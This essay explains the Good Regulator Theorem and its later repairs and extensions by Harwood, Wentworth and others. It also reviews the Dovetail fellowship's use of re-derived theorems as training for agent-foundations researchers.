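# Re-deriving classic cybernetics theorems as training for agent-foundations researchers

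## The Good Regulator Theorem and what its proof shows

Agent foundations is mathematical research, mostly without experiments, on what agents, goals, optimization and world models are. Some people learning the field practise by re-proving an old cybernetics theorem in plain notation and publishing the explanation. The best-documented case is the Good Regulator Theorem of 1970, which Alfred Harwood worked through in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) as a fellow under the researcher Alex Altair. Altair wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) that he encourages fellows to write such explainers because the writing exposes the limits of what they have understood. The theorem suits this purpose because its proof is short and its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", would answer a central question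 of the field if it were true as stated.

### What Conant and Ashby wanted

Cybernetics was a mid-twentieth-century science of regulation and feedback. The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined it as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine", a phrase Crutchfield quotes in *Requisite Complexity*, an introduction to the 1970 paper. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was a leading theorist of cybernetics. Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked.

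When Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, engineers and scientists were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres, hoping that a model might help. Nobody had shown that a model was necessary, and a sponsor could always suspect that some other method would have worked better. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that one was necessary, so that a designer could start on a model without worrying that the work would turn out useless.

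Conant and Ashby also meant the theorem to apply to the brain. Others had suggested that the brain might work by modelling its surroundings. Conant and Ashby argued that if every successful regulator must be a model, and the brain regulates its owner's survival, then the brain must be a model too, which would give neurology a theoretical foundation.

Many later writers have accepted the result as stated. Harwood put the paper's citations at over 1,700. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem, some as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces its influence on control theory and the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms and brains maintain themselves.

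### The setting

The theorem involves three random variables. The system S is the state of the world, which takes the values s1, s2 and so on with fixed probabilities. The regulator R is the action taken in response. The outcome Z is a fixed function of the two, Z = ψ(R, S). Conant and Ashby gave the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where S represents the movements of the bird and gun, R the events in the hunter's brain, and Z whether the shot hits.

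Only the policy, written P(R|S), can be chosen. It gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy, the probabilities of the states and the function ψ together determine how often each outcome occurs.

What makes one policy better than another? The natural test would be whether Z lands in some set of good outcomes, and Conant and Ashby discussed that test first. For the theorem they chose a different one, the Shannon entropy of Z:

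H(Z) = Σ P(z) log₂ (1/P(z)), summed over all outcomes z.

Entropy measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have 1.585 bits. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy to the size of an error because it also works for outcomes that can be sorted into kinds but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. However, entropy ignores whether an outcome is useful. Harwood uses an example from an earlier primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, an oven temperature, scores almost perfectly.

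A "good" regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense has to satisfy two conditions:

- H(Z) is as low as any policy can make it.
- The policy contains no unnecessary randomness. If a regulator tosses a coin between two actions where either alone would do equally well, it is, in their phrase, "unnecessarily complex".

### The proof

The main step in the argument is a lemma about the first condition. Suppose a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, but in some state s that occurs with nonzero probability, it uses two actions that lead to different outcomes. Let p and q be the total probabilities of these two outcomes across all states, with p ≥ q.

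Now alter the policy at s alone. Use the action that leads to the likelier outcome a little more often and the other a little less, so that an amount of probability δ moves across. Only two terms in the entropy sum change, and differentiating them gives

dH/dδ = log₂ [(q − δ) / (p + δ)].

For any positive δ, the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so entropy falls. This holds even if the two outcomes were equally likely at first, because the first small shift makes one more likely than the other. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator already had the lowest possible entropy, so at each state, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Z is therefore a function of S, or H(Z|S) = 0. The argument relies on the fact that making two probabilities more unequal lowers entropy, which Conant and Ashby simply stated. Harwood devotes a section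 to this fact, and little else in the proof is hard once a reader understands it.

The lemma fixes the outcome at each state, but several actions may produce that outcome, and an optimal regulator can choose among them at random without harm. To meet the second condition, the regulator can instead pick one of those actions at each state and always use it. This leaves Z, and therefore its entropy, unchanged, and every probability in the policy is now one or zero. Each state then has exactly one action, so R = h(S) for some function h, and the theorem is no more than this result.

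For simplicity, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. The argument above does not need this assumption because it applies to one policy at a time.

### An example with three states

The following example adapts one of Harwood's and adds a fourth action. The three states are equally likely, and the table gives the outcome of each action in each state.

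| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | z1 | z2 | z3 | z1 |
| **s2** | z2 | z1 | z1 | z1 |
| **s3** | z3 | z2 | z1 | z1 |

One possible regulator tosses a fair coin to choose between r1 and r2 at s1, plays r2 at s2 and plays r3 at s3. It gets z1 except when s1 comes up and the coin selects r2, so z1 has probability 5/6 and z2 has probability 1/6. The entropy is (5/6) log₂ (6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6, or about 0.65 bits. At s1 this regulator uses two actions with different outcomes, which the lemma forbids. Weighting the coin to select r1 three times in four lowers the entropy to about 0.41 bits, and playing r1 every time lowers it to 0.

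If the regulator instead always chooses r2 at s1, the policy becomes deterministic, but z2 now occurs a third of the time and the entropy rises to about 0.92 bits. Moving probability to the more likely outcome always lowers the entropy, but moving it to the less likely one lowers the entropy only if that outcome ends up more likely than the other was originally.

Besides entropy, the mutual information between R and S is worth tracking. It is the number of bits an observer learns about the state from knowing the action. If "model" means stored information about S, one would want to check at least this quantity.

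| Actions at s1, s2, s3 | H(Z), bits | Mutual information of R and S, bits | "Good"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 or r2 by coin toss; r2; r3 | 0.65 | 1.126 | No, entropy too high |
| r1; r2; r3 | 0 | 1.585 | Yes |
| r1; r2 or r3 by coin toss; r3 | 0 | 1.126 | No, needlessly random |
| r4; r4; r4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| r1; r1; r1 | 1.585 | 0 | No, entropy too high |

The regulator that always plays r4 is awkward for anyone who wants a theorem about models, because its actions carry no information about the state. It still counts as "good" on both criteria, since its entropy is zero and it uses no randomness, and R is a function of S only in the sense that any constant is. The regulator that tosses a coin at s2 fails the simplicity condition, even though its actions carry 1.126 bits of information about the state.

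Thobani makes the same point with golf. If a green slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, but nobody would call its angle a model of where the hole is. Harwood also declines to call a constant regulator a model.

The table also violates the assumption that optimal policies share one distribution of outcomes, yet the theorem still holds. Playing r2 at s1, r1 at s2 and r2 at s3 yields z2 every time, again with zero entropy. The definition of a good regulator does not rule out z2, even if z2 is the room at 350°F.

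### From the theorem to the title

Conant and Ashby wrote in their abstract that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, so that either side can be recovered from the other. The theorem gives only a mapping h from S to R, which may send many states, or all of them, to the same action. In the example, playing r1, r2 and r3 in turn gives a one-to-one mapping, but the proof gives no reason to prefer this to always playing r4, which does not.

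Conant and Ashby spent several pages on the word "model". Their examples ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, to a subway map on which only the connections are right, and they found no natural line between model and non-model. They granted that an author might seem able to make a title like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions. They settled on a sense in which the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h". So in this theorem "model" means only a function of S.

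That is a very weak property, because every deterministic policy has it, including bad ones. Always playing r1 is a function of S, and in the example it produces the most spread-out outcomes possible. The theorem is more useful for narrowing the search for the best regulator, as Conant and Ashby pointed out. Anyone searching can ignore random policies and consider only the mappings from states to actions. With three states and four actions there are 64 of these, of which 13 are optimal.

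The word "every" in the title is also too strong. In their first comment on the proof, Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and described those as unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues therefore read the theorem as covering only some good regulators. Thobani restates the result as an existence claim: if a system has a good regulator, it has one whose action is a function of S. Thobani also doubts that the noiseless regulator is always the simplest, since a noiseless device may be harder to build than one with some noise. This seems right, and it matters for the brain, because we can't assume that noiseless regulators were easier to evolve than noisy ones.

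Conant and Ashby introduced a problem in which disturbances such as snow or a gust of wind acted on the system, and the regulator received information about them by some route. Their proof instead allows any policy P(R|S), so the regulator can observe S exactly. Wentworth, who repairs the result in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), complains there that they switched problems without saying so. The lemma depends on the switch because its key step changes the action at one state only, which requires a regulator that can distinguish that state from all the others. If r4 is removed from the example and the regulator cannot distinguish s1 from s2, no remaining action gives the same outcome at both, so the entropy cannot be zero. Readers have raised a related difficulty about thermostats, which sense the room's temperature, and so Z rather than S.

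A regulator that sees S perfectly can be a function of S simply by copying the state into its action. A brain has to work out the state of the world from partial evidence and remember it until it is needed, and the proof includes neither partial evidence nor memory. Conant and Ashby nevertheless ended their paper by claiming that there could "no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment". If "model" there means stored information about the environment, their theorem does not support the claim.

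## Re-proving the theorem in order to understand it

Conant and Ashby's paper is hard to read, which may be one reason so many people have taken its title at face value. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood calls it "notoriously unfriendly to readers". Conant and Ashby discuss several set-ups and draw several diagrams, but prove their theorem for only one set-up. They also use unusual notation and terms such as "coenetic variable" that few people outside cybernetics would recognise.

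The paper's lack of clarity can help a learner, because explaining it requires deciding what each symbol means, which set-up the proof covers and which of the surrounding claims the proof supports. It is easy to agree with a clearer paper without working these things out.

### Why Harwood wrote the explainer

Harwood first looked for an existing guide. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* had a good summary, but Wentworth referred readers to the 1970 paper for the proof. The mathematician John Baez had written a blog post trying to work out what the paper meant, but Harwood wanted an intuitive explanation. Scholten's primer was clear but ran to 44 pages, and the first 15 explained mappings and conditional probability. Harwood found nothing in control theory textbooks, though he admits he did not search them exhaustively. On the question site Stack Exchange, a request for a rigorous proof had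 gone unanswered for five years.

Harwood therefore wrote a medium-length account, "partly to test my understanding of the theorem" and partly to fill the gap. He published it in November 2024, after Altair and four others had commented on a draft.

### What he did with the proof

Much of the work was deciding what to leave out. Harwood kept one set-up and one notation, ignored Wentworth's later improvements, and put off the question of what counts as a model until the end.

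Harwood then restated the lemma as H(Z|S) = 0. Conant and Ashby had written that two actions taken in the same state must lead to the same outcome. Harwood also gave two wordier versions, one close to the original, and said he was "pretty sure" that his own was equivalent.

It is, because H(Z|S) is the average, over all states, of the entropy that Z has in each state. Entropy is never negative, so the average is zero only if the entropy is zero in every state that occurs. Each of those states then allows only one outcome, as Conant and Ashby's wording requires. A learner who rewords the lemma has to make this check, which someone who only reads it may never think to do.

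To show that making two probabilities more unequal lowers entropy, Scholten's primer uses calculus. Harwood accepts that method but adds another, which makes the reason easier to see. Take two outcomes with probabilities p and q, let w = p + q, and treat all the other outcomes as a separate group. The entropy then splits into three parts:

H(Z) = h(w) + w · h(p/w) + (1 − w) · H(others)

Here h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and H(others) is the entropy within the group of other outcomes. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the result is one of the chosen pair, the second is the uncertainty about which of the pair it is, and the third is the uncertainty among the rest.

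Moving probability from q to p leaves w unchanged, so only the second term can change. The function h is highest for a fair coin and decreases on both sides, so if p is already at least as large as q, the move makes the coin less fair and the entropy drops. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 have an entropy of about 1.52 bits. Moving 0.1 from the second outcome to the first gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which lowers the entropy to about 1.36 bits. The second term accounts for all of that fall, dropping from 0.55 to 0.39.

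Next, Harwood made up the three-state system that the earlier example is adapted from. A reader can calculate each entropy by hand and compare it with the theorem's prediction.

At the end he returns to the question he had put off. The proof had produced only a function from states to actions, and that function may be constant, so he concluded that the result is "a pretty neat theorem about random variables and entropy" and that little about models follows from it alone. He also wrote that the theorem was now a lot clearer to him. This is a self-report, but his conclusion supports it, since he could hardly have reached it from the title and abstract.

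### How readers responded

Harwood published the explainer on LessWrong, a forum where much agent foundations work appears. The site's moderators "curated" it, their way of recommending a post. In the curation notice, they praised him for setting out to understand something confusing and sharing the result, and called the clarification valuable because the theorem's title is so misleading. One reader had worked through the same series of unsatisfactory guides, given up, and wished somebody would write exactly this.

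Other comments give some idea of what readers learned. A researcher studying AI regulation in the European Union, who was still learning to think in formal terms, applied the set-up to that field. The European Commission and related bodies became R, AI development became S, and the effects on society became Z. The researcher saw at once that such a regulator cannot observe S perfectly, and perfect observation is the theorem's most limiting assumption. Another commenter missed the main point and based an argument about AI alignment on the claim that a good regulator "must contain a model" of its system, although the post concludes otherwise.

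Readers of the published explainer also found a problem that Harwood and the five people who read his draft had missed. He had introduced the set-up with a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. Readers objected that real thermostats sense the outcome, Z. Harwood replied that his diagram covered a single time step and that copies of it could be chained together. Readers answered that even in the chain no arrow should run from S to R, because each action responds to the previous outcome. This exchange is a good reason to publish such exercises instead of keeping them in a notebook.

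### Altair's case for explainers

In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair supports explainers partly because they show fellows the limits of their understanding and partly because good explanations are scarce. He argues that researchers who are good at producing results aren't necessarily good at communicating them, and that academic incentives push people to write papers that are harder to understand.

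His other reasons concern the writer. At the start of a project, a fellow is already trying to make sense of unfamiliar papers, and an explainer puts that work in writing. Seeing where the explanation breaks down helps the fellow decide whether to study the subject further. Fellows also get practice at communicating before they have their own results to write up.

Altair and Harwood describe some of these benefits directly. Others are visible only in what Harwood wrote.

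| Skill | Evidence | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a particular result | Harwood found the theorem much clearer afterwards | Reported by the learner |
| Noticing where one's understanding stops | Altair gives this as a reason for the exercise | Reported by the mentor |
| Communicating with other researchers | Altair expects it to help fellows write up later results | Expected by the mentor |
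| Separating a theorem from the claims around it | Harwood proves the result and rejects the usual reading of it | Inferred from the text |
| Making up small cases to test a claim | Harwood compares several regulators on one three-state system | Inferred from the text |
| Seeing which assumptions could be dropped | Harwood points out two that Wentworth had relaxed: that the regulator sees S perfectly, and that S and R fix the outcome exactly | Inferred from the text |

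The inferred skills are closer to what a researcher needs, but the evidence that the exercise teaches them is weaker. Harwood may have had all of them before he read Conant and Ashby's paper. Altair was also struck, after the fellowship and an earlier project, by how independent writing skill is from research skill. If he is right, a well-written explainer is weak evidence that its writer will prove something new.

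Explainers can also teach later learners. Winter Cross, a mathematician who later joined the fellowship, commented on an explainer of the Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory usually summarised as saying that a feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment's dynamics. Cross found the explainer approachable for a newcomer but questioned a step that put the joint states of the controller and its environment into a single numbered sequence. Cross asked whether the states could form a cycle, or whether two of them could lead to the same next state. The reply confirmed that they could, and corrected Cross's earlier belief that the principle also implied a one-to-one correspondence between controller and environment.

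### What the first fellowship cost and produced

Altair advertised the fellowship in September 2024, with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow joined from a project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. The fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 Altair had paid them about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work.

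In that time they wrote eight main posts. Four were explainers, two contained original results that Altair calls small, and two set out ideas the fellows had not yet formalised. Dovetail, the research group that grew out of the fellowship, keeps a list called *Our Writings*, which includes explainers on the Good Regulator Theorem and the Internal Model Principle and a detailed account of the proof in a recent paper on causal world models. The list also includes Harwood's extension of the Good Regulator Theorem to regulators that cannot observe S perfectly, which he published within two months of his explainer.

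Altair wrote that the fellowship had produced no papers because it did not yet have results that deserved one. Fellows spent most of the three months getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations. The same thing had happened with a different group at AI Safety Camp. He extended the fellowship by several months, hoping that research would follow.

The fellowship is hard to interpret as a test of the exercise. Altair had turned away applicants whose mathematics was too weak or whose interests were too far from his own, so the fellows were already likely to do well. They worked on four separate projects and met to read papers and textbooks together, a practice Altair finds extremely helpful. Four fellows are too few to show how much they gained from writing explainers and how much from the reading, the conversations or three months of paid study.

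### Is it worth the time?

Altair concedes that a good explainer takes the fellows a long time and arguably comes at the expense of new research, though "so far it has seemed worth it". But later in the same report, while explaining why there were no papers, he wonders whether encouraging explainers was a mistake.

By his figures, dividing all the paid time equally among the eight posts gives roughly 120 hours and $3,000 for each. This overstates the time and money spent on writing, since the total also covers reading, meetings and ideas that led nowhere. Altair does not say how long any one explainer took, so we don't know how many hours fellows might have saved by skipping them.

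The programme was cheap by the standards of AI safety training. MATS (2026), a non-profit that trains researchers in AI alignment and security, offers each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing and meals. Two months of this support for one person costs more than Altair had paid all four of its fellows by mid-February.

Other programmes do publish more. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship since early 2025 have published work from it. Altair's explanation for such differences is that most projects that yield papers quickly are experimental. A fellow can train a small model, run an experiment and write up even an unexpected result, whereas a failed attempt at a theorem usually leaves much less to publish. This explanation seems fair, but it also means the comparison can't show whether Altair's fellows would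 have found more without the explainers.

The best answer to the objection is that a newcomer who needs weeks or months to learn the background can't produce good theorems during that time anyway. Writing the explainer adds only the time needed to turn private notes into something a stranger can follow, and it gives other people something they can use even if the fellow never proves anything. The argument is weaker once a fellow knows the field, because they could then spend the same hours on research.

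In early 2025, Altair also tried to hire contractors to write out the proofs of the Good Regulator Theorem and the Internal Model Principle in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Plenty of people were interested, but he soon judged that the work would cost far more than it was worth. AI systems now write Lean proofs of much longer arguments, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for a proof as short as Conant and Ashby's. But a finished Lean proof would do little for a learner, because the steps were never the main difficulty. A regulator that always takes the same action meets the theorem's definition of "good", and Lean would not flag an error if someone called that regulator a model.

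### The later rounds

The fellowship continued with money from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Harwood, a fellow in the first round, now led the group with Altair.

For the round that began in autumn 2025, Dovetail (2025) offered ten weeks, extendable to a full year, at a rate of £36,000 a year. Dovetail estimated in the advertisement that newcomers need about six weeks to see how the concepts of agent foundations relate to the research problems. Harwood and Altair did not expect results in the remaining four weeks, but they required a write-up of some kind as good practice.

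Several of the projects they suggested started from an existing theorem, though by then the theorems came from well beyond cybernetics. One was to write an explainer for Brudno's theorem, a 1983 result about the complexity of paths through a dynamical system. Another was to take a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on information and control and extend it from one time step to several. A third was to adapt a recent proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment.

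*Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five closing talks for January and February 2026. Léo Cymbalista's introduced computational mechanics, the study of the smallest models that predict a random process as well as possible. His written explainer, *What is computational mechanics*, uses much the same method as Harwood's. In one example, a process emits ones and zeros but never two zeros in a row. Predicting it requires remembering only whether the last symbol was a zero, so two states are enough. Cymbalista then builds a three-state model of the same process that also tracks whether the number of ones since the last zero is odd or even. The larger model predicts no better, so comparing the two makes clear what "smallest" means. Cross's talk presented an original result, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, on what an agent's behaviour reveals about its internal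 structure.

This round also led to a paper, dated 4 February 2026, less than five months after applications closed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. Before proving anything new, Cifuentes restates the original definitions in slightly different notation, illustrates them with a world of five states in a row, and summarises the original proof. These pages serve much the same purpose as an explainer, and they set out the two assumptions that the rest of the paper removes.

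Cifuentes's paper is the best evidence that time spent on somebody else's proof need not take away from new results. But it is only one paper, and the 2025 theorem it builds on was already in modern notation. For the round that had to finish by mid-August 2026, Dovetail (2026) raised the pay to £30 an hour, or £12,000 for ten full-time weeks, and kept the required write-up. In the previous year's advertisement, Dovetail had warned that results in general tend to take longer than ten weeks, but it now said this only of "big results".

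## Repairing and extending the theorem

An old theorem's faults may also make it worth redoing, since each one suggests a result that nobody has proved yet. In February 2021 Wentworth published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which changes the theorem in three steps to give the word "model" a substantive meaning. The post was research, not a trainee's exercise, but it left one question open, which Harwood answered almost four years later as a fellow.

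### Wentworth's three steps

The first step is to give the regulator an observation X instead of S itself. Wentworth begins with the case where X determines S exactly, as a photograph of a chessboard shows where the pieces are. Two photographs of the same position in different light correspond to the same S. The 1970 proof still works, and a good regulator takes the same action for both photographs. R is again a function of S, but a regulator can no longer achieve this by copying its input.

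The second step replaces least entropy with greatest expected utility, where a utility function u scores each outcome. After seeing x, the regulator picks the action r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) u(ψ(r, s)), summed over all states s.

The observation affects this sum only through the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given what the regulator observed. A regulator therefore gains nothing by responding differently to two observations with the same posterior, and Wentworth counts doing so as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on P(S|X), even when X leaves S uncertain. In this version of the theorem, having a model means behaving as if the regulator had estimated S.

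The third step is the important one. The regulator sees X, stores something about it in a memory M, and then loses access to X. A later input T determines the regulator's task, and the regulator chooses R using only M and T. M has to be as small as possible without making the regulator's decisions worse.

The argument that M must hold the posterior treats the regulator's plan after each observation as a list of actions, one for every possible task. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best plan. Two observations with the same posterior share that plan, so the smallest memory does not distinguish them. If the set of tasks is rich enough that any two different posteriors have different best actions on at least one task, then different posteriors require different plans. Because the plan depends on M, they also require different values of M. M therefore has the same value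 for two observations exactly when they have the same posterior, which means it holds P(S|X), in some encoding, and nothing else.

Take a system where S is 0 or 1 and four observations are equally likely. One task is an even-odds bet that S = 1. Another is a ticket that costs 65 and pays 100 if S = 1, so the ticket is worth buying only if the probability that S = 1 is above 0.65.

| Observation | P(S=1\|X) | Even-odds bet | Ticket at 65 | M for the first bet only | M for both bets |
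|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | decline | decline | a | a |
| x2 | 0.2 | decline | decline | a | a |
| x3 | 0.6 | take | decline | b | b |
| x4 | 0.7 | take | take | b | c |

If the even-odds bet is the only task, M needs two values, or 1 bit, and is the same whether the posterior is 0.6 or 0.7. With the ticket added, M needs three values, one for each distinct posterior. Its entropy is then 1.5 bits, still less than the 2 bits needed to store the observation. A regulator that keeps only two values can at best break even on the ticket, while the one with three values gains 5 on average when the observation is x4.

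Here "model" means stored information about S, which is much closer to what Conant and Ashby's title suggests. The model is still limited, because M holds the probabilities of the states but not how actions lead to outcomes, which is in the rule that turns M and T into an action. Two bets are enough here only because there are three posteriors. If there were a fourth posterior of 0.75, M would not have to distinguish it from 0.7 unless the regulator had a further task. If the memory can be larger than necessary, M must still determine the posterior, but it may hold other things too.

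Real agents are unlikely to make perfect decisions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a related result for agents that only do well on average, and credits Wentworth with the style of argument. The agent places bets, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose one side of a bet wins 70% of the time. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability w succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.4w, so its regret is about 0.57w. If its regret is 5%, it picks the wrong side less than 9% of the time. Such an agent must bet differently in two situations that call for opposite bets, so its memory must differ between them. Bets with nearly even odds reveal much less about its memory, because picking the wrong side barely lowers its chance of success.

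### The question Wentworth left open

Wentworth proved his second result for expected utility and wrote that he was "not sure whether this result holds for minimum entropy". With utility, the regulator can find the best action for each observation separately, because overall expected utility is an average over observations. The entropy of Z is not such an average. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and the regulator makes z1 certain after one and z2 certain after the other. Z then has 1 bit of entropy, even though the observation determines the outcome. Whether z2 is a good result after the second observation depends on what the regulator does after the first.

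Wentworth compared this to embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extended the original result to this case without that complication. His regulator sees only X, which may leave S uncertain, and the outcome may be partly random even when S and R are fixed.

Suppose that after some observation x the regulator sometimes takes action a and sometimes action b. Keep the rest of its policy fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of Z if it always took a at x, and B the distribution if it always took b. If it takes a with probability q, the actual distribution is the mixture qA + (1 − q)B. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. This leaves four cases:

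- If A has lower entropy than B, the regulator does best by always taking a.
- If B has lower entropy, it does best by always taking b.
- If A and B are different but have equal entropy, either action alone is better than any mixture.
- If A and B are the same, the choice makes no difference, and the requirement of simplicity rules out the coin toss.

The third case is the least obvious. Suppose one of two equally likely observations always leads to z3, and after the other, action a leads to z1 and action b leads to z2. Always taking a or always taking b gives 1 bit of entropy. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives z3 probability 1/2 and z1 and z2 probability 1/4 each, which raises the entropy to 1.5 bits.

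A good regulator is therefore a function of X. To show that it depends only on P(S|X), Harwood uses concavity again. If two observations have the same posterior, an action produces the same distribution of outcomes after either of them. A regulator that takes a after one and b after the other is then equivalent to one that sees a single combined observation and randomises between a and b. If a and b lead to different distributions of outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing one action for both observations. If they lead to the same distribution, the variation serves no purpose. Counting this variation as unnecessary complexity stretches Conant and Ashby's idea, since the regulator no longer randomises, but Wentworth had already stretched it in the same way.

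Harwood also dropped Conant and Ashby's assumption of a single optimal distribution of outcomes. He first thought his proof needed Z to be an exact function of S and R, but later corrected the post when he saw that it did not.

The result is modest, and Harwood told a commenter that he had only wanted to resolve an issue Wentworth had left open. He also said it would have been "cool" if the entropy problem had turned out to involve embedded agency. The proof uses little beyond the concavity of entropy, which is closely related to the fact about unequal probabilities in his explainer. By 2026 he had co-written a research paper, which Nayebi cites among recent work on recovering an agent's model of the world. His progress is what one would expect if repairing a theorem is a way into research, but one person's case can't show that the explainer caused it.

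### Behaviour and structure

Wentworth's first two results and Harwood's describe only how a regulator's actions depend on its inputs. A regulator that meets their conditions behaves as if it calculated P(S|X) and then decided, but it need not calculate that probability. In the betting example, a table with the entries "x1: decline, x2: decline, x3: take, x4: take" gives perfect decisions about the even-odds bet without calculating a probability.

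This matters because of the agent-like structure problem, the question of whether something that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. Harwood writes that his theorem and the original may help to describe agent-like behaviour but cannot answer this question. A month later he published a post on lookup tables. According to Dovetail's summary, it starts from the idea that a very large table takes a longer program to write down than a rule that computes the same answers. A limit on program length might therefore rule out such tables, even though behaviour alone does not.

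Wentworth's third result goes further because it places a memory, M, inside the regulator and proves what M contains. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* lists his post as a selection theorem, a result showing that anything selected for a certain behaviour must have a certain property. But the theorem doesn't show that the regulator plans or searches, since one lookup table could turn X into M and another could turn M and T into an action.

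### The Internal Model Principle

The Internal Model Principle is about models inside feedback regulators, so it sounds like the theorem about structure that the fellows wanted. Harwood and Jose Faustino both wrote explainers of an abstract version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. In this version, a fixed rule takes a controller and its environment from one joint state to the next, and they stay within a set of good states.

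The proof rests on two conditions. The first is that while regulation succeeds, the controller receives no error signal, so its next state depends only on its present one. The second is that watching the controller for long enough reveals the joint state in which the controller and environment started. If two different joint states had the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, and watching it could not distinguish them. That would contradict the second condition, so each controller state belongs to just one joint state and therefore determines the state of the environment.

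When the theorem is written out like this, its conclusion is very close to its assumptions. A reader of Harwood's explainer complained about this, and Harwood mostly agreed, replying that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. Faustino struggled to think of a nontrivial example and asked readers to send him one.

In May 2025 Harwood listed seven ways to improve the principle. In one of his examples, clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton both show the right time. Either clock reveals the state of the other, so each counts as a model of the other. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running. Harwood wanted a causal link, so that a change in the world would change the model. He also wanted the controller to keep responding to the world when all is well, to model bad states as well as good ones, and to steer from bad to good. His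 other requests were for randomness, explicit actions by the controller, and conditions strict enough to exclude things that are plainly not agents.

A later fellow used this list to test an alternative version of the theorem. In this version, the controller's plan is part of the system, and the question is how much of the system's dynamics someone could infer from the plan. The fellow admitted that there was nothing to prove, because the proposal amounts to a definition of an internal model, and left randomness for later work. The posts give a clear list of what a better theorem would need, but none proves one.

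### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

The fellows had more to work with in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which comes from a 2004 paper and is the subject of an explainer from December 2025. The theorem gives a lower limit on the information a regulator must use, even if the regulator is far from optimal. S is now the state of the world before the action and Z its state afterwards. In the notation used here, the theorem is

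H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R).

The left side is the fall in entropy. I(S;R) is the mutual information between the state and the action. B is the largest fall that any "blind" policy, whose action does not depend on S, could achieve from any starting distribution of S. To reduce entropy by more than B, a policy needs at least one bit of information about S for each extra bit of reduction.

The proof groups the cases by the regulator's action. Where the regulator took action r, it acted like a blind regulator that always takes r, but with a different starting distribution. The entropy within that group therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B. Knowing the action cannot raise the entropy of Z on average, so H(S|R) − H(Z) ≤ B. Adding I(S;R), which equals H(S) − H(S|R), to both sides gives the theorem. B has to cover every starting distribution because the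 groups can start from different ones, a detail the explainer's writers took a long time to appreciate.

Their main example is a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five bits at random, and the player enters a string too. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who can see the first k bits copies them and guesses 1 for the rest.

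Here B is 1 bit, because a blind player who always enters 11111 can turn an even chance of 00000 or 11111 into a certain 00000, and no blind player can do better. The theorem then guarantees that the player's actions carry at least as much information as the fall in entropy minus 1 bit.

| Bits seen | H(Z), bits | Fall in entropy, bits | Guaranteed information, bits | Actual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
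| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

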